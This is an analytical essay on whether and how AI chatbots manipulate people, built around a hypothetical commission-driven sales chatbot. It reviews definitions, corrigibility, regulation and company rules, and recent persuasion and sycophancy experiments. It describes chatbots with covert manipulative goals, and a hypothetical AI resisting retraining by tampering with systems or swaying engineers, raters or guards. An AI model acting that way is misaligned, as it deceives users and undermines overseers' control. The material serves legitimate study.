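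Sven Nyholm, in the same 2022 collection as Gorin, approaches technological manipulation through Baron's idea of recklessness, which doesn't require a conscious plan. But Baron's manipulator still wants something from other people, and it is debatable whether a chatbot wants anything. Recklessness fits the company much better. If the company rewarded commission without checking how the chatbot earned it, the company was reckless towards Maya even though it didn't plan to frighten her.

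Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, concludes instead that the charge of manipulation is often mistaken. Standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which is absent in many cases of algorithmic curation. The influence may still be harmful, and it may wrong people in some way other than manipulation.

The dispute matters a good deal for deciding whom to blame, but less for the reciprocity criterion, because one can ask whether a good reply would change a chatbot's aim without deciding whether the chatbot has a mind. Maya's complaint about the price changed the chatbot's next offer, but not the aim it was trained to pursue.

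Gorin's chapter comes closer to this question in its discussion of domination. He suggests that someone's power over you is arbitrary if no effective rule forces them to track your reasons when they use it. No such rule constrained Maya's chatbot. A rule requiring it to mention any cheaper machine with the same features would have given her reasons more weight, even though she still couldn't have persuaded it to stop pursuing commission.

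### Conditions that engineers could test

Engineers need definitions that they can apply to a particular system. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, proposed one at DeepMind when GPT-3 was still new. They took Noggle's list of Irving's tactics and put a language model in Irving's place. On their definition, a model's communication is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

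1. A person registers something from the model.
2. She responds in a way that benefits the model.
3. She responds that way because the model has bypassed her rational deliberation, led her into a faulty mental state, or put her under pressure by making refusal costly.

"Benefit" here can simply mean a higher reward in training. Kenton and colleagues included it to separate systematic manipulation from error. If the chatbot gave Maya the wrong size for the €500 machine and she bought it for that reason, the chatbot would have misled her but gained hardly anything.

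Their definition requires neither intent nor harm. They would count a trick that led Maya to the better machine, because they would rather know about such behaviour even when it helps someone. They admit that this makes the definition very broad, since a joke or a plot twist may also work by briefly giving people a false belief. Maya's case meets all three conditions. She wrongly believes that only the more expensive machine protects against leaks, and her purchase raises the chatbot's reward.

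The definition is also too narrow in one respect. Suppose the company had never rewarded commission, and the chatbot had only learned to imitate transcripts of pushy salespeople. It might give Maya the same advice, but it would gain nothing when she followed it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection and concludes that one has to look at the whole training process. It doesn't settle on a definition, but examines four features that a definition might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

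A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the system's reward during training. Researchers can represent this in a causal influence diagram, a graph of what a system decides, what its decisions affect and what it gains. Part of the graph for Maya's chatbot would be:

recommendation → Maya's fear of leaks → purchase → commission

The chatbot has an incentive to control Maya's fear because a path runs from its decision through her fear to its reward. If the company instead earned €20 on every sale, the chatbot would no longer gain by steering her to the more expensive machine, but it could still gain by frightening her into buying either machine. If the company rewarded the chatbot for everything she spent over several years, it might also gain by gradually teaching her to distrust cheap brands.

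An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An untrained system could produce manipulative text by chance, and a system that would be rewarded for frightening people may never learn to do so.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that it has a mind like ours, and they insist that its designers remain responsible. One promising test is to change how the world responds and see whether the system adapts. Engineers could train the chatbot further on simulated customers who leave as soon as it mentions leaks. If it switched to warning them about fires, that would look like planning. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. If a definition of manipulation leaves intent out, a single accident while a system is trying things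 at random in training could count as manipulation.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that people who are aware of an influence are persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Mike's guilt trip is a counterexample because it was open and unwelcome but didn't coerce Janice. It is also unclear what a system has to hide to count as covert. Maya knew she was talking to a chatbot but didn't know how the company had trained it. Researchers can't settle this just by asking users, since people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on defining the law's terms, treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

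Whether the chatbot harmed Maya depends on what would have happened otherwise. It cost her €400 if she would have bought the €500 machine, but saved her €200 if she would have fallen for an advert and bought one for €1,100. For recommendation systems that affect people's political views, the choice of comparison is political. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulative, but that would include a program that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn more, even though that is why people use it.

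By 2026, Google DeepMind's researchers treated damage to reasoning as the central condition for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* distinguishes two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does "process harm", because it tries to bypass a person's judgment. It also does "outcome harm", but only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them. If the chatbot exploited Maya's fear and she bought nothing, it would have done only process harm.

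They measure process harm by counting manipulative cues in what a model writes, although in their experiments the number of cues did not consistently predict how much people changed. Their definition requires a manipulator to undermine reasoning deliberately, but a count of cues can't show that a model acted deliberately. In practice, they seem to have set aside the dispute about intent. This is sensible before a model's release, when testers can observe what the model does but not how it will affect millions of customers.

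Covertness is the condition most directly about transparency. DeepMind's 2026 definition also involves transparency, because it contrasts manipulation with persuasion that relies on open goals. Kenton and colleagues include transparency only indirectly, when a model hides something to create a false belief.

None of these conditions is about openness to influence. The condition about incentives comes closest, because training can give a chatbot an aim that no customer can talk it out of. But if the company had rewarded the chatbot for how satisfied customers were a year later, its aim would have been just as fixed, and Maya would probably have been glad that it was.

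### Byrnes on counsel and manipulation

Maya knew that she wanted clean clothes and a dry ceiling, but people are often much less sure what they want, and conversations change their minds about it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI that might resemble the human brain, suspects that this makes it impossible to draw a precise line between good advice and manipulation.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that we ordinarily decide who is manipulating whom by tracing an action back to somebody's free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the result to Bob. But Ahmed's decisions have causes too, including hunger and things other people have told him. An AI that understood him well enough would see no point where outside influences stop and his own will begins. The Stanford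 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument about free will that compares living in a deterministic universe to having someone reprogram all one's desires.

Byrnes adds that the choice of word partly expresses approval or disapproval, since people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. He notes that there are books called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, but not *How to Manipulate People into Liking You*.

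One commenter replied that deception can be explained without mentioning free will. Somebody tells you something false, you believe it, and you act in a way that serves their preferences instead of yours. This seems right, and it covers most of what happened to Maya. Byrnes answered that he discussed free will mainly to make readers doubt that a precise definition must exist. His problem is harder when an AI changes what people want by telling them true things.

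Byrnes considers several proposals. In 2024, Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, suggested that an AI should avoid making people's values differ from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms offered this only as a stopgap and admitted that it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms answered in the comments that the rule protects only what people value for its own sake, not their plans. An AI could tell you that a shop was closed, but it couldn't tell you intense stories about the suffering of pigs to make you care more about pigs. Byrnes then softened his objection, but he still had no good idea how to build such a complicated distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

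The rule fails differently in Maya's case because the chatbot didn't alter her values. She already wanted a dry ceiling, and the chatbot only misdirected her plan for getting one. The rule would therefore allow the sales trick but forbid the stories about pigs, which might be true and important.

Another possible standard is what a person would conclude after unlimited time to think in good conditions. An AI would be counselling her if it moved her towards that conclusion and manipulating her if it moved her away. Byrnes thinks this idea is worth considering, but he doubts that such reflection would have a definite result, and he doesn't know how to train an AI to aim at it. A commenter described a related proposal from the Alignment Research Center, in which an AI would act only if the person's possible future selves, including those who had lived through the AI's other options, would approve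 on the whole. It could not show someone an irresistible advert for paperclips, because the future selves who had never seen the advert would hate a world full of paperclips. The commenter guessed that this proposal would work badly on its own for extremely intelligent systems.

Byrnes has more sympathy for an AI that gives people relevant information but is indifferent to what they end up wanting. Such an AI would solve Maya's problem, since it would have told her about both valves. He still rejects this approach because he hopes AI will discover surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. He thinks an AI can't explain a difficult idea well unless it cares whether the listener understands. He would like it to resemble a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and works out how to help.

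A commenter suggested that an AI could aim for people to understand the evidence fully without aiming for any particular conclusion. These aims are hard to separate in mathematics, where a pupil who understands the proof that √2 is irrational will accept the theorem, but they are easy to separate on disputed questions, and this seems the best reply in the discussion. Another commenter noted that a conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand, and may feel exactly like the helpful nerd.

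Several other ideas fail for simpler reasons. An AI that avoided having large effects would have to avoid good advice as well as manipulation, since both can change a life. Game theory usually takes people's goals as given, so it can't explain which ways of changing them are acceptable. Abram Demski proposed recognising an agent by whether others can predict its ends better than its means, but someone whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paperclips could still pass this test by pursuing them in unpredictable ways. Jacob Cannell had argued for AI that increases people's power to achieve their aims. In his reply to Byrnes, he accepted that manipulating people might be the best way for such an AI to do this, and said that any approach will face similar trade-offs, as parents do with children.

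An AI could also learn what is manipulative from people's own judgments, but Byrnes worries that it might gradually change those judgments too. One commenter was more hopeful about an AI that follows instructions, because its user could tell it to report anything she might object to. For example, it might admit that it likes pink ponies and has been making futures full of ponies sound attractive, and she could tell it to stop. Someone else replied that an AI that wanted ponies badly enough would prevent her from asking.

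Byrnes may be right that there is no precise line, but some cases are clearly manipulation and others clearly are not. People can tell day from night without knowing the exact minute one becomes the other. Byrnes is looking for a concept that a superintelligent system could not exploit, which is a much higher standard than Maya needs to complain about a washing machine. His argument does count strongly against treating every change in a person's goals as manipulation. Buber's educator and Freire's leaders try to change what people want, and two people who are open to each other's influence must be able to change each other's goals.

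### Accepting correction

An AI's goals can change as well, usually because its developers retrain it. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it, including being shut down. Harms thinks developers should make corrigibility an AI's only objective. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, explains that developers would reward models for being willing to shut themselves down or surrender power, and give them no separate moral values.

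Suppose the company finds out about the talk of leaks and decides to retrain the chatbot. A much more capable chatbot might prevent this by tampering with the company's computers. It might also talk the engineers out of it, perhaps by convincing them that customers love the warnings. Byrnes points out that neither fits what people normally mean by corrigibility. The engineers are supposed to control the chatbot through their decisions, so if the chatbot controls those decisions, it is controlling itself, even if the off switch still works.

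In 2021, Kenton and colleagues worried about two forms of manipulation. A model might manipulate the people who rate its answers into rating them more highly, or persuade the people guarding it to give it internet access. To address the first, they suggested that someone who had not taken part in a conversation should judge it, which would help only if the judge was harder to fool than the participant.

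If the engineers ask a corrigible chatbot how retraining will affect sales, it should still be able to tell them honestly that sales will probably fall. It would be manipulating them if it invented the figure, or raised the subject only with the engineer whose bonus depended on sales. Corrigibility therefore requires a distinction between informing and manipulating, which Byrnes thinks nobody can make precise. One commenter thought a natural version of this distinction must exist, because a mind that divides problems into parts couldn't work if the parts kept hijacking one another's goals, but admitted that one can't tell from this argument what the natural version is.

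Corrigibility also differs from openness to influence. A corrigible chatbot changes because the people in charge decide to change it, with or without a good reason, whereas an open one would change because someone, whether in charge or not, gave it a good reason. Maya's chatbot could be perfectly corrigible, in that the company could retrain it overnight, even if nothing she typed affected its aim. A chatbot whose aims any customer could change would be worse, since some customers are fraudsters. She would also be no better off with a sycophantic chatbot, which agrees with its users whatever the merits of their views.

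### What the law and the companies require

The European Union's AI Act restricts manipulation mainly according to its effects. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

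In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission accepted that a system can fall under the ban because it learned manipulative techniques in training, even if its provider didn't want it to. The word "purposefully" might suggest a narrower ban, covering only manipulation that someone intends. The Commission also said that lawful persuasion is outside the ban.

Maya's chatbot probably impaired her ability to make an informed decision, but a loss of €400 may not be significant harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* uses a lower threshold, partly because researchers can't ethically do serious harm to volunteers, and partly because small harms can add up. If the chatbot caused a million customers to lose €400 each, the total loss would be €400 million.

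AI companies have written rules for their own models that don't depend on how much harm results. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, which include evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, but not techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them. This test resembles the publicity tests for nudges, but it applies within a single conversation. A shop that builds its assistant on Claude may restrict it to certain products but may not turn it against its customers. Under these rules, the assistant could warn Maya about leaks, because leaks are a real problem, but it couldn't let her think that only the more expensive machine had a valve.

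In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. The agenda in Maya's case is arguably the company's, so this rule may not cover it. But OpenAI also tells its models, by default, not to withhold information that would materially change what a user understands to be true, and the information about the cheaper machine's valve is of that kind.

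OpenAI puts several of these rules under the heading "Seek the truth together", which recalls the joint search for truth that Dowding once required of honest persuaders. The heading comes closer to reciprocity than anything in Article 5, but a model can follow the specific rules about misleading people without being ready to change its aim. Anthropic gives Claude some chance to influence the company, though this doesn't help Maya. Claude may openly disagree with Anthropic about being corrected or shut down, as long as it doesn't resist by illegitimate means such as lying.

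| Definition or rule | Is transparency a condition? | Is openness to influence a condition? | Verdict on Maya's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorin | No | No | Only the company can be the manipulator, and only if it acted deliberately |
| Pepp and co-authors | No | No | Manipulative, if playing on her fear bypasses her reasoning |
| Klenk | No | No | Manipulative, if carelessness in its training is enough |
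| Kenton and colleagues | Only indirectly, through false beliefs | No | Manipulative |
| Carroll and colleagues | Probably | No | Incentive and covertness are present, but intent and harm are uncertain |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Yes, since persuasion needs transparent goals | No | Manipulative, even if she buys nothing |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Partly, since it covers subliminal and deceptive techniques | No | Banned only if the harm is significant |
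| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | Yes | Not towards customers | Breaks the rules |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | Yes | Not as a specific rule | Breaks the default rule against misleading users |
| Reciprocity criterion, strong version | No | Yes | Manipulative, if no reply could change its aim |

Suppose the company changes the chatbot so that it tells Maya about the commission and both valves. It then recommends the €900 machine for its longer guarantee and leaves her to decide whether that is worth the extra €400. The chatbot is still pursuing commission, and nothing Maya says could change that, so the strong reciprocity criterion still counts this as manipulation. Klenk might too, if the company made the chatbot honest only because honesty sold more machines. The other definitions and rules would probably allow it, and Maya has little to complain about, since she can see that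 the chatbot is selling and can buy the cheaper machine.

She would have a stronger complaint if the chatbot had first asked her ten questions about her laundry and then recommended the €900 machine regardless of her answers. Like Sam at his disciplinary hearing, she would have put effort into answers that could not affect the outcome.

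## What experiments show about influence between people and chatbots (2024–2026)

Nothing Maya told the shopping chatbot about her laundry could change what it recommended. In January 2024, Esposito, Entsminger and Tse predicted that persuasive chatbots in general would be like this. In *The Threat of Persuasive AI*, a Project Syndicate commentary, they wrote that such a chatbot would take essentially no emotional or physical risk and would have hardly any capacity to be persuaded in return. A user might get it to concede a point, but they thought that persuading someone means changing a belief, and that a concession in one chat is only a momentary agreement.

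They are surely right about the risk, since a chatbot has no reason to be embarrassed if it loses an argument about school uniforms. It is less obvious that users can't persuade a chatbot, and several later experiments provide evidence on this.

### When people argue with a chatbot

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured how both people and a chatbot changed when they debated each other. They recruited 266 American adults and gave each one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some participants read a statement opposing their view and could look things up online. Others argued for at least ten minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to take the opposite side. The rest argued with a personalised version that also had information about them, including their age, occupation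 and opinions.

Everyone rated their agreement before and after. To get a comparable rating from the model, the researchers gave it the finished conversation and asked how far it agreed. These are the average changes on a five-point scale:

| Group | Change in the person | Change in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | None, since there was no conversation |
| Argued with the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
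| Argued with the personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Arguing with a chatbot changed people's ratings slightly more than reading a statement did, but the differences were not statistically significant. The averages count changes in either direction, so even the 0.75 average may partly reflect people rating the same question a little differently the second time.

The chatbot's position moved much more than the person's, mostly towards the person's. The gap between the standard chatbot and its users shrank from 3.46 points to 1.71. The chatbot seldom changed sides, but on average it moved closer to neutral. In 89 of the 166 conversations, the two came closer mainly because the chatbot moved, and in 36 mainly because the person did.

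Jiang and colleagues say that personal stories were the most likely to change the stance of either the person or the chatbot. Their figures hardly support this for the chatbot, which shifted after 40% of messages containing a personal story, 40% of those with an emotional appeal and 41% of those with a logical one. One participant wrote about starting volunteer work only because the school required it, and then coming to love it. The chatbot replied that it appreciated the experience and said the story showed how a requirement can spark a passion. The researchers' software recorded this reply as a change of stance. It may have been one, but people often say such things to be polite.

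A bigger problem with treating the shift as persuasion is that GPT-4o may simply have drifted from the view the researchers assigned it back towards the balanced answers it usually gives. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed some participants to discuss the topic with it without arguing for their own side.

Even if the participants' arguments did move the chatbot, it may have been too easy to move. At least half of the participants who chatted with it rated its sycophancy (being overly agreeable) 5 or more out of 9. Jiang and colleagues suspect that it gave way to strong opinions rather than flattering anyone. Their experiment can't settle this, because they didn't compare good arguments with bad ones.

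### Good reasons and mere insistence

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked four small models factual questions. When a model answered correctly, they replied with a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it answered incorrectly, they gave it a note containing evidence for the right answer. In one example, a model credits Tchaikovsky with a violin concerto and corrects itself after reading that Max Bruch wrote it. They also presented the same notes as the user's opinion.

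| Model | Gave up a correct answer when the user insisted | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the note was the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 54% | 40% |

The two Llama models gave up correct answers in response to insistence alone at least as readily as they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. Qwen3-8B was much better at distinguishing the two situations. All four models were less willing to accept a note presented as the user's opinion, which is odd if they mainly tend to please the user.

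Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found something similar in much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They added a false claim to each question and varied who made it. The models followed the claim much more often when it came from an apparently reliable source, such as an expert, than from the user. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

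In some trials, the researchers also told the models that only a private grader would see the answer. This should reduce agreement meant to please the user, but the user's claim had about the same effect either way. On factual questions, then, the models' agreement seems to come more from accepting claims too readily than from flattery. Still, they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

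Making a model less sycophantic can also make it stubborn. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases, against 78% for its sister model Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's suggestion in only 27% of cases, against 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggestions were correct. Ma and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure. On one set of questions, it gave in to insistence 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often.

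These results show that the idea of openness to influence is incomplete. If openness only means that a good reply could change the influencer's mind, a model that gives in to every reply is perfectly open. A useful definition must also require the influencer to keep its position when the reply is bad.

That is harder to test on moral questions, which have no answer key. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm. Each model answered on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for a different position. When that position was one or two points away, each model moved, on average, 30% to 50% of the way toward it. When it was four or more points away, the models became less sure of their first answer but almost never adopted the recommended one.

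Like people, the models were more receptive to views close to their own. This isn't simple sycophancy, since a sycophant would agree with the user however far apart their views were. It isn't quite openness either, because the distance mattered even after Wang and Koch allowed for how persuasive each argument was. The models also resembled people in giving extra weight to a position when the researchers falsely told them it was their own earlier answer. A user could therefore influence a chatbot by inventing something it had said before, and most people would call that manipulation if she did it to a friend.

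Models and people respond to different features of an argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind with records of whether it did. The judgments and the records agreed only slightly. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotion. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research which found that larger models and models that reason before answering are harder to persuade. This could be because they have better judgment, or because they are stubborn in the way Opus 5 is.

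### What a reply can change

A language model works out each answer from its weights, which are numbers its developer set during training, and the text it is given. That text includes the conversation and usually some company instructions that the user doesn't see. Arguing with a chatbot adds to this text but doesn't change the weights.

| What might change | Who can change it | How long it lasts |
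|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's next answers | The user, by what she types | Usually until the chat ends, or longer if the service keeps notes about her |
| Its instructions | The company that runs it | Until the company rewrites them |
| The trained model | The developer, by training it further | Until the developer trains or replaces it again |
| The company's aims | Its managers and owners, sometimes under pressure from customers or the law | Until they change their minds |

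If Tonya persuades Irving at breakfast that she should take the job, he will probably still think so at dinner. A participant who persuaded GPT-4o to soften its view on community service had no such lasting effect. In a new conversation, it would have opposed her again from the start, because the researchers' instruction was still in place. Meanwhile, other copies could be defending its original view.

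Esposito and his co-authors were therefore largely right if persuading a chatbot means changing anything beyond the current conversation. But the user may not need a lasting change. If Maya gets the chatbot to recommend the €500 washing machine, she can buy it and leave, and it hardly matters to her that the next customer will hear the same talk of leaks.

They also expected companies to use concessions in later training, but that wouldn't necessarily make a chatbot more open. A company that rewards its chatbot for commission would treat Maya's successful objection as a lost sale, and training on many such conversations could teach the chatbot to avoid the subject that prompted it. Her objection would then have changed the model in the opposite direction from the one she argued for.

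A chatbot that yields to its user can still influence them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews research in which people who had talked to agreeable models became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They also trusted these models more and considered them less biased. For example, someone who complains about her sister to a sycophantic chatbot may come away angrier, even though the chatbot only agreed with her.

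### Chatbots against professional persuaders

Jiang's participants hardly changed their views, but other experiments have found large effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

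The human persuaders were debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
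| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI match the debaters' message length and reply speed, its effect fell to that of the coached debaters, and its average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

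Persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of objections. A person facing 37 claims can answer only a few, so she may have little chance to influence the conversation even if the chatbot would respond to a good objection.

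In the fourth experiment, AI competed with canvassers from a British fundraising firm to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7. Around four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

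An earlier study by several of the same researchers, published in 2025, tested what makes a model persuasive. In it, 76,977 people each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. A developer that rewards persuasion alone may therefore get a chatbot that makes more claims and gets more of them wrong, even if nobody wanted it to mislead people.

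Instructions can also make chatbots strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models told to promote the theory could raise belief in it substantially, just as models told to argue against it could lower belief. Participants rated the models that promoted the theory as more collaborative. Telling these models to give only accurate information made them much less effective. A company therefore has a great deal of power over what its chatbot argues for and whether it argues honestly, and users usually can't judge this from how cooperative the chatbot seems.

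None of these persuaders, human or AI, had any reason to change their own minds. The human debaters received bonuses for persuading people, and nobody recorded whether they came to doubt their own side. The experiments measured one-way persuasion by both humans and AI, so they don't show that the AI was better than people at dialogue.

### Eight weeks in secret and one open conversation

In all of these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversation and chose the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government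 to everyone. The chatbot was to raise the subject only where it fit naturally, for example when someone asked about the economy.

At the end of the experiment, some people who had used the ordinary chatbot had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by about 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero. On a broader measure of attitudes, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

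The covert chatbot said much less about basic income than the open one, so the results don't show that open persuasion works better because it is open. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never heard about it. When it did raise the subject, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert effect was still small among people the chatbot did reach, but those people heard only a brief aside during a chat about something else, such as mortgages.

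A hidden aim can have a larger effect when the user raises the subject. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as money, work and relationships. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as getting the user to spend more or to rely on the chatbot instead of friends. After one conversation, people's beliefs had moved about 10 points on a 100-point scale towards the harmful aim. Versions with a hidden but kindly aim, such as encouraging rest, had no detectable effect. Shen and colleagues point out that many people may already have believed that rest is good for them, so their beliefs had less room to move. The difference therefore doesn't show that bad advice is more convincing.

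Maya resembles Shen's participants more than Velez's, because she asked the chatbot for advice about what it had been trained to sell.

Users of the covert political chatbot were slightly more likely than other users to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Its owner may therefore lose customers, though the chatbot itself risks nothing. Velez and colleagues think a company could get larger effects by having the chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but that people would then be more likely to notice.

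The people in the open conversation were far more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still influenced them. Transparency may have made that influence fairer. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. By that standard, an open conversation can be legitimate however well it persuades, though someone who faces dozens of claims in ten minutes can't inspect many of them.

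Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 Italians discuss climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths with a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Most people's convictions stayed fairly stable. Software detected a logical fallacy in about one message in six, from people and chatbots alike. The website encouraged participants to challenge the chatbot with prompts such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", but the ratings afterwards covered participants' opinions, not whether the chatbot had changed its position.

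Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is so far no evidence of AI persuading people in the real world on a scale near what laboratory studies might suggest. That may be because few people choose to spend fifteen minutes arguing with a chatbot about a subject like tax policy. This explanation applies less to chatbots that people consult for advice, because those users choose the subject and are already paying attention.

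### Tests for manipulation

Most of these experiments measured persuasion in general, but researchers at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation, which they define as influence that undermines the target's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covers nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five rounds. The researchers always gave the model a covert goal. In some conversations they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in others they told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one option.

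Afterwards, participants rated their beliefs again and decided whether to back them with a commitment in principle and then with money. The model used manipulative tactics when the researchers told it to, and it changed some people's beliefs and behaviour. The results varied by topic and country, so a model that seems safe on health in Britain may not be safe on money in India.

The researchers call their measure of change "persuasive efficacy" because they can't tell how much of the change came from manipulation. Suppose Gemini gives someone two sound reasons to buy a bond and also frightens her about inflation. If she buys it, they can't tell from her decision alone whether the reasons or the fear convinced her. To find out, they would have to compare people who heard the same reasons with and without the scare.

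In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models without human participants. They wrote 1,000 situations, such as someone deciding whether to change careers, and gave each model a hidden objective. GPT-4o played the user for four rounds, and a second copy of GPT-4o scored the model's messages and private reasoning for 15 manipulative tactics. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest total scores. GPT-5.4 is about as capable but scored lower, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative.

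Models with higher manipulation scores also tended to leave the simulated user less able to hold on to her own judgment, with a very strong correlation of about −0.89. But a language model played the user, and it may give in to things that would merely annoy a person. The measure also treats all resistance as good, although a user who never gives way may be stubborn rather than independent-minded. Measuring sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer has the same drawback.

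Two of the 15 tactics, doubling down and denying facts, appeared in none of the 13,000 conversations. The absence of these obvious refusals to listen doesn't show that the models were open to influence, because Yue and colleagues also list tactics in which a model lowers the user's guard by appearing to concede something while it goes on pursuing a hidden goal. The canvasser who pretends to learn from voters does the same thing, which Habermas would call concealed strategic action.

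### What a test of reciprocity would need

These experiments measured different things in the person and in the chatbot:

| Study | What it measured in the person | What it measured in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Change of opinion | Change of stance within the conversation |
| Ma and colleagues | Nothing, since researchers supplied the replies | Whether it changed its answer after insistence or evidence |
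| Shapira and colleagues | Nothing, since researchers supplied the claims | Whether it followed claims from better or worse sources |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Change of opinion, and donations | Number and accuracy of its claims |
| Velez and colleagues | Change of opinion, and whether people noticed | How often it raised the subject |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Change of belief and behaviour | Number of manipulative tactics |
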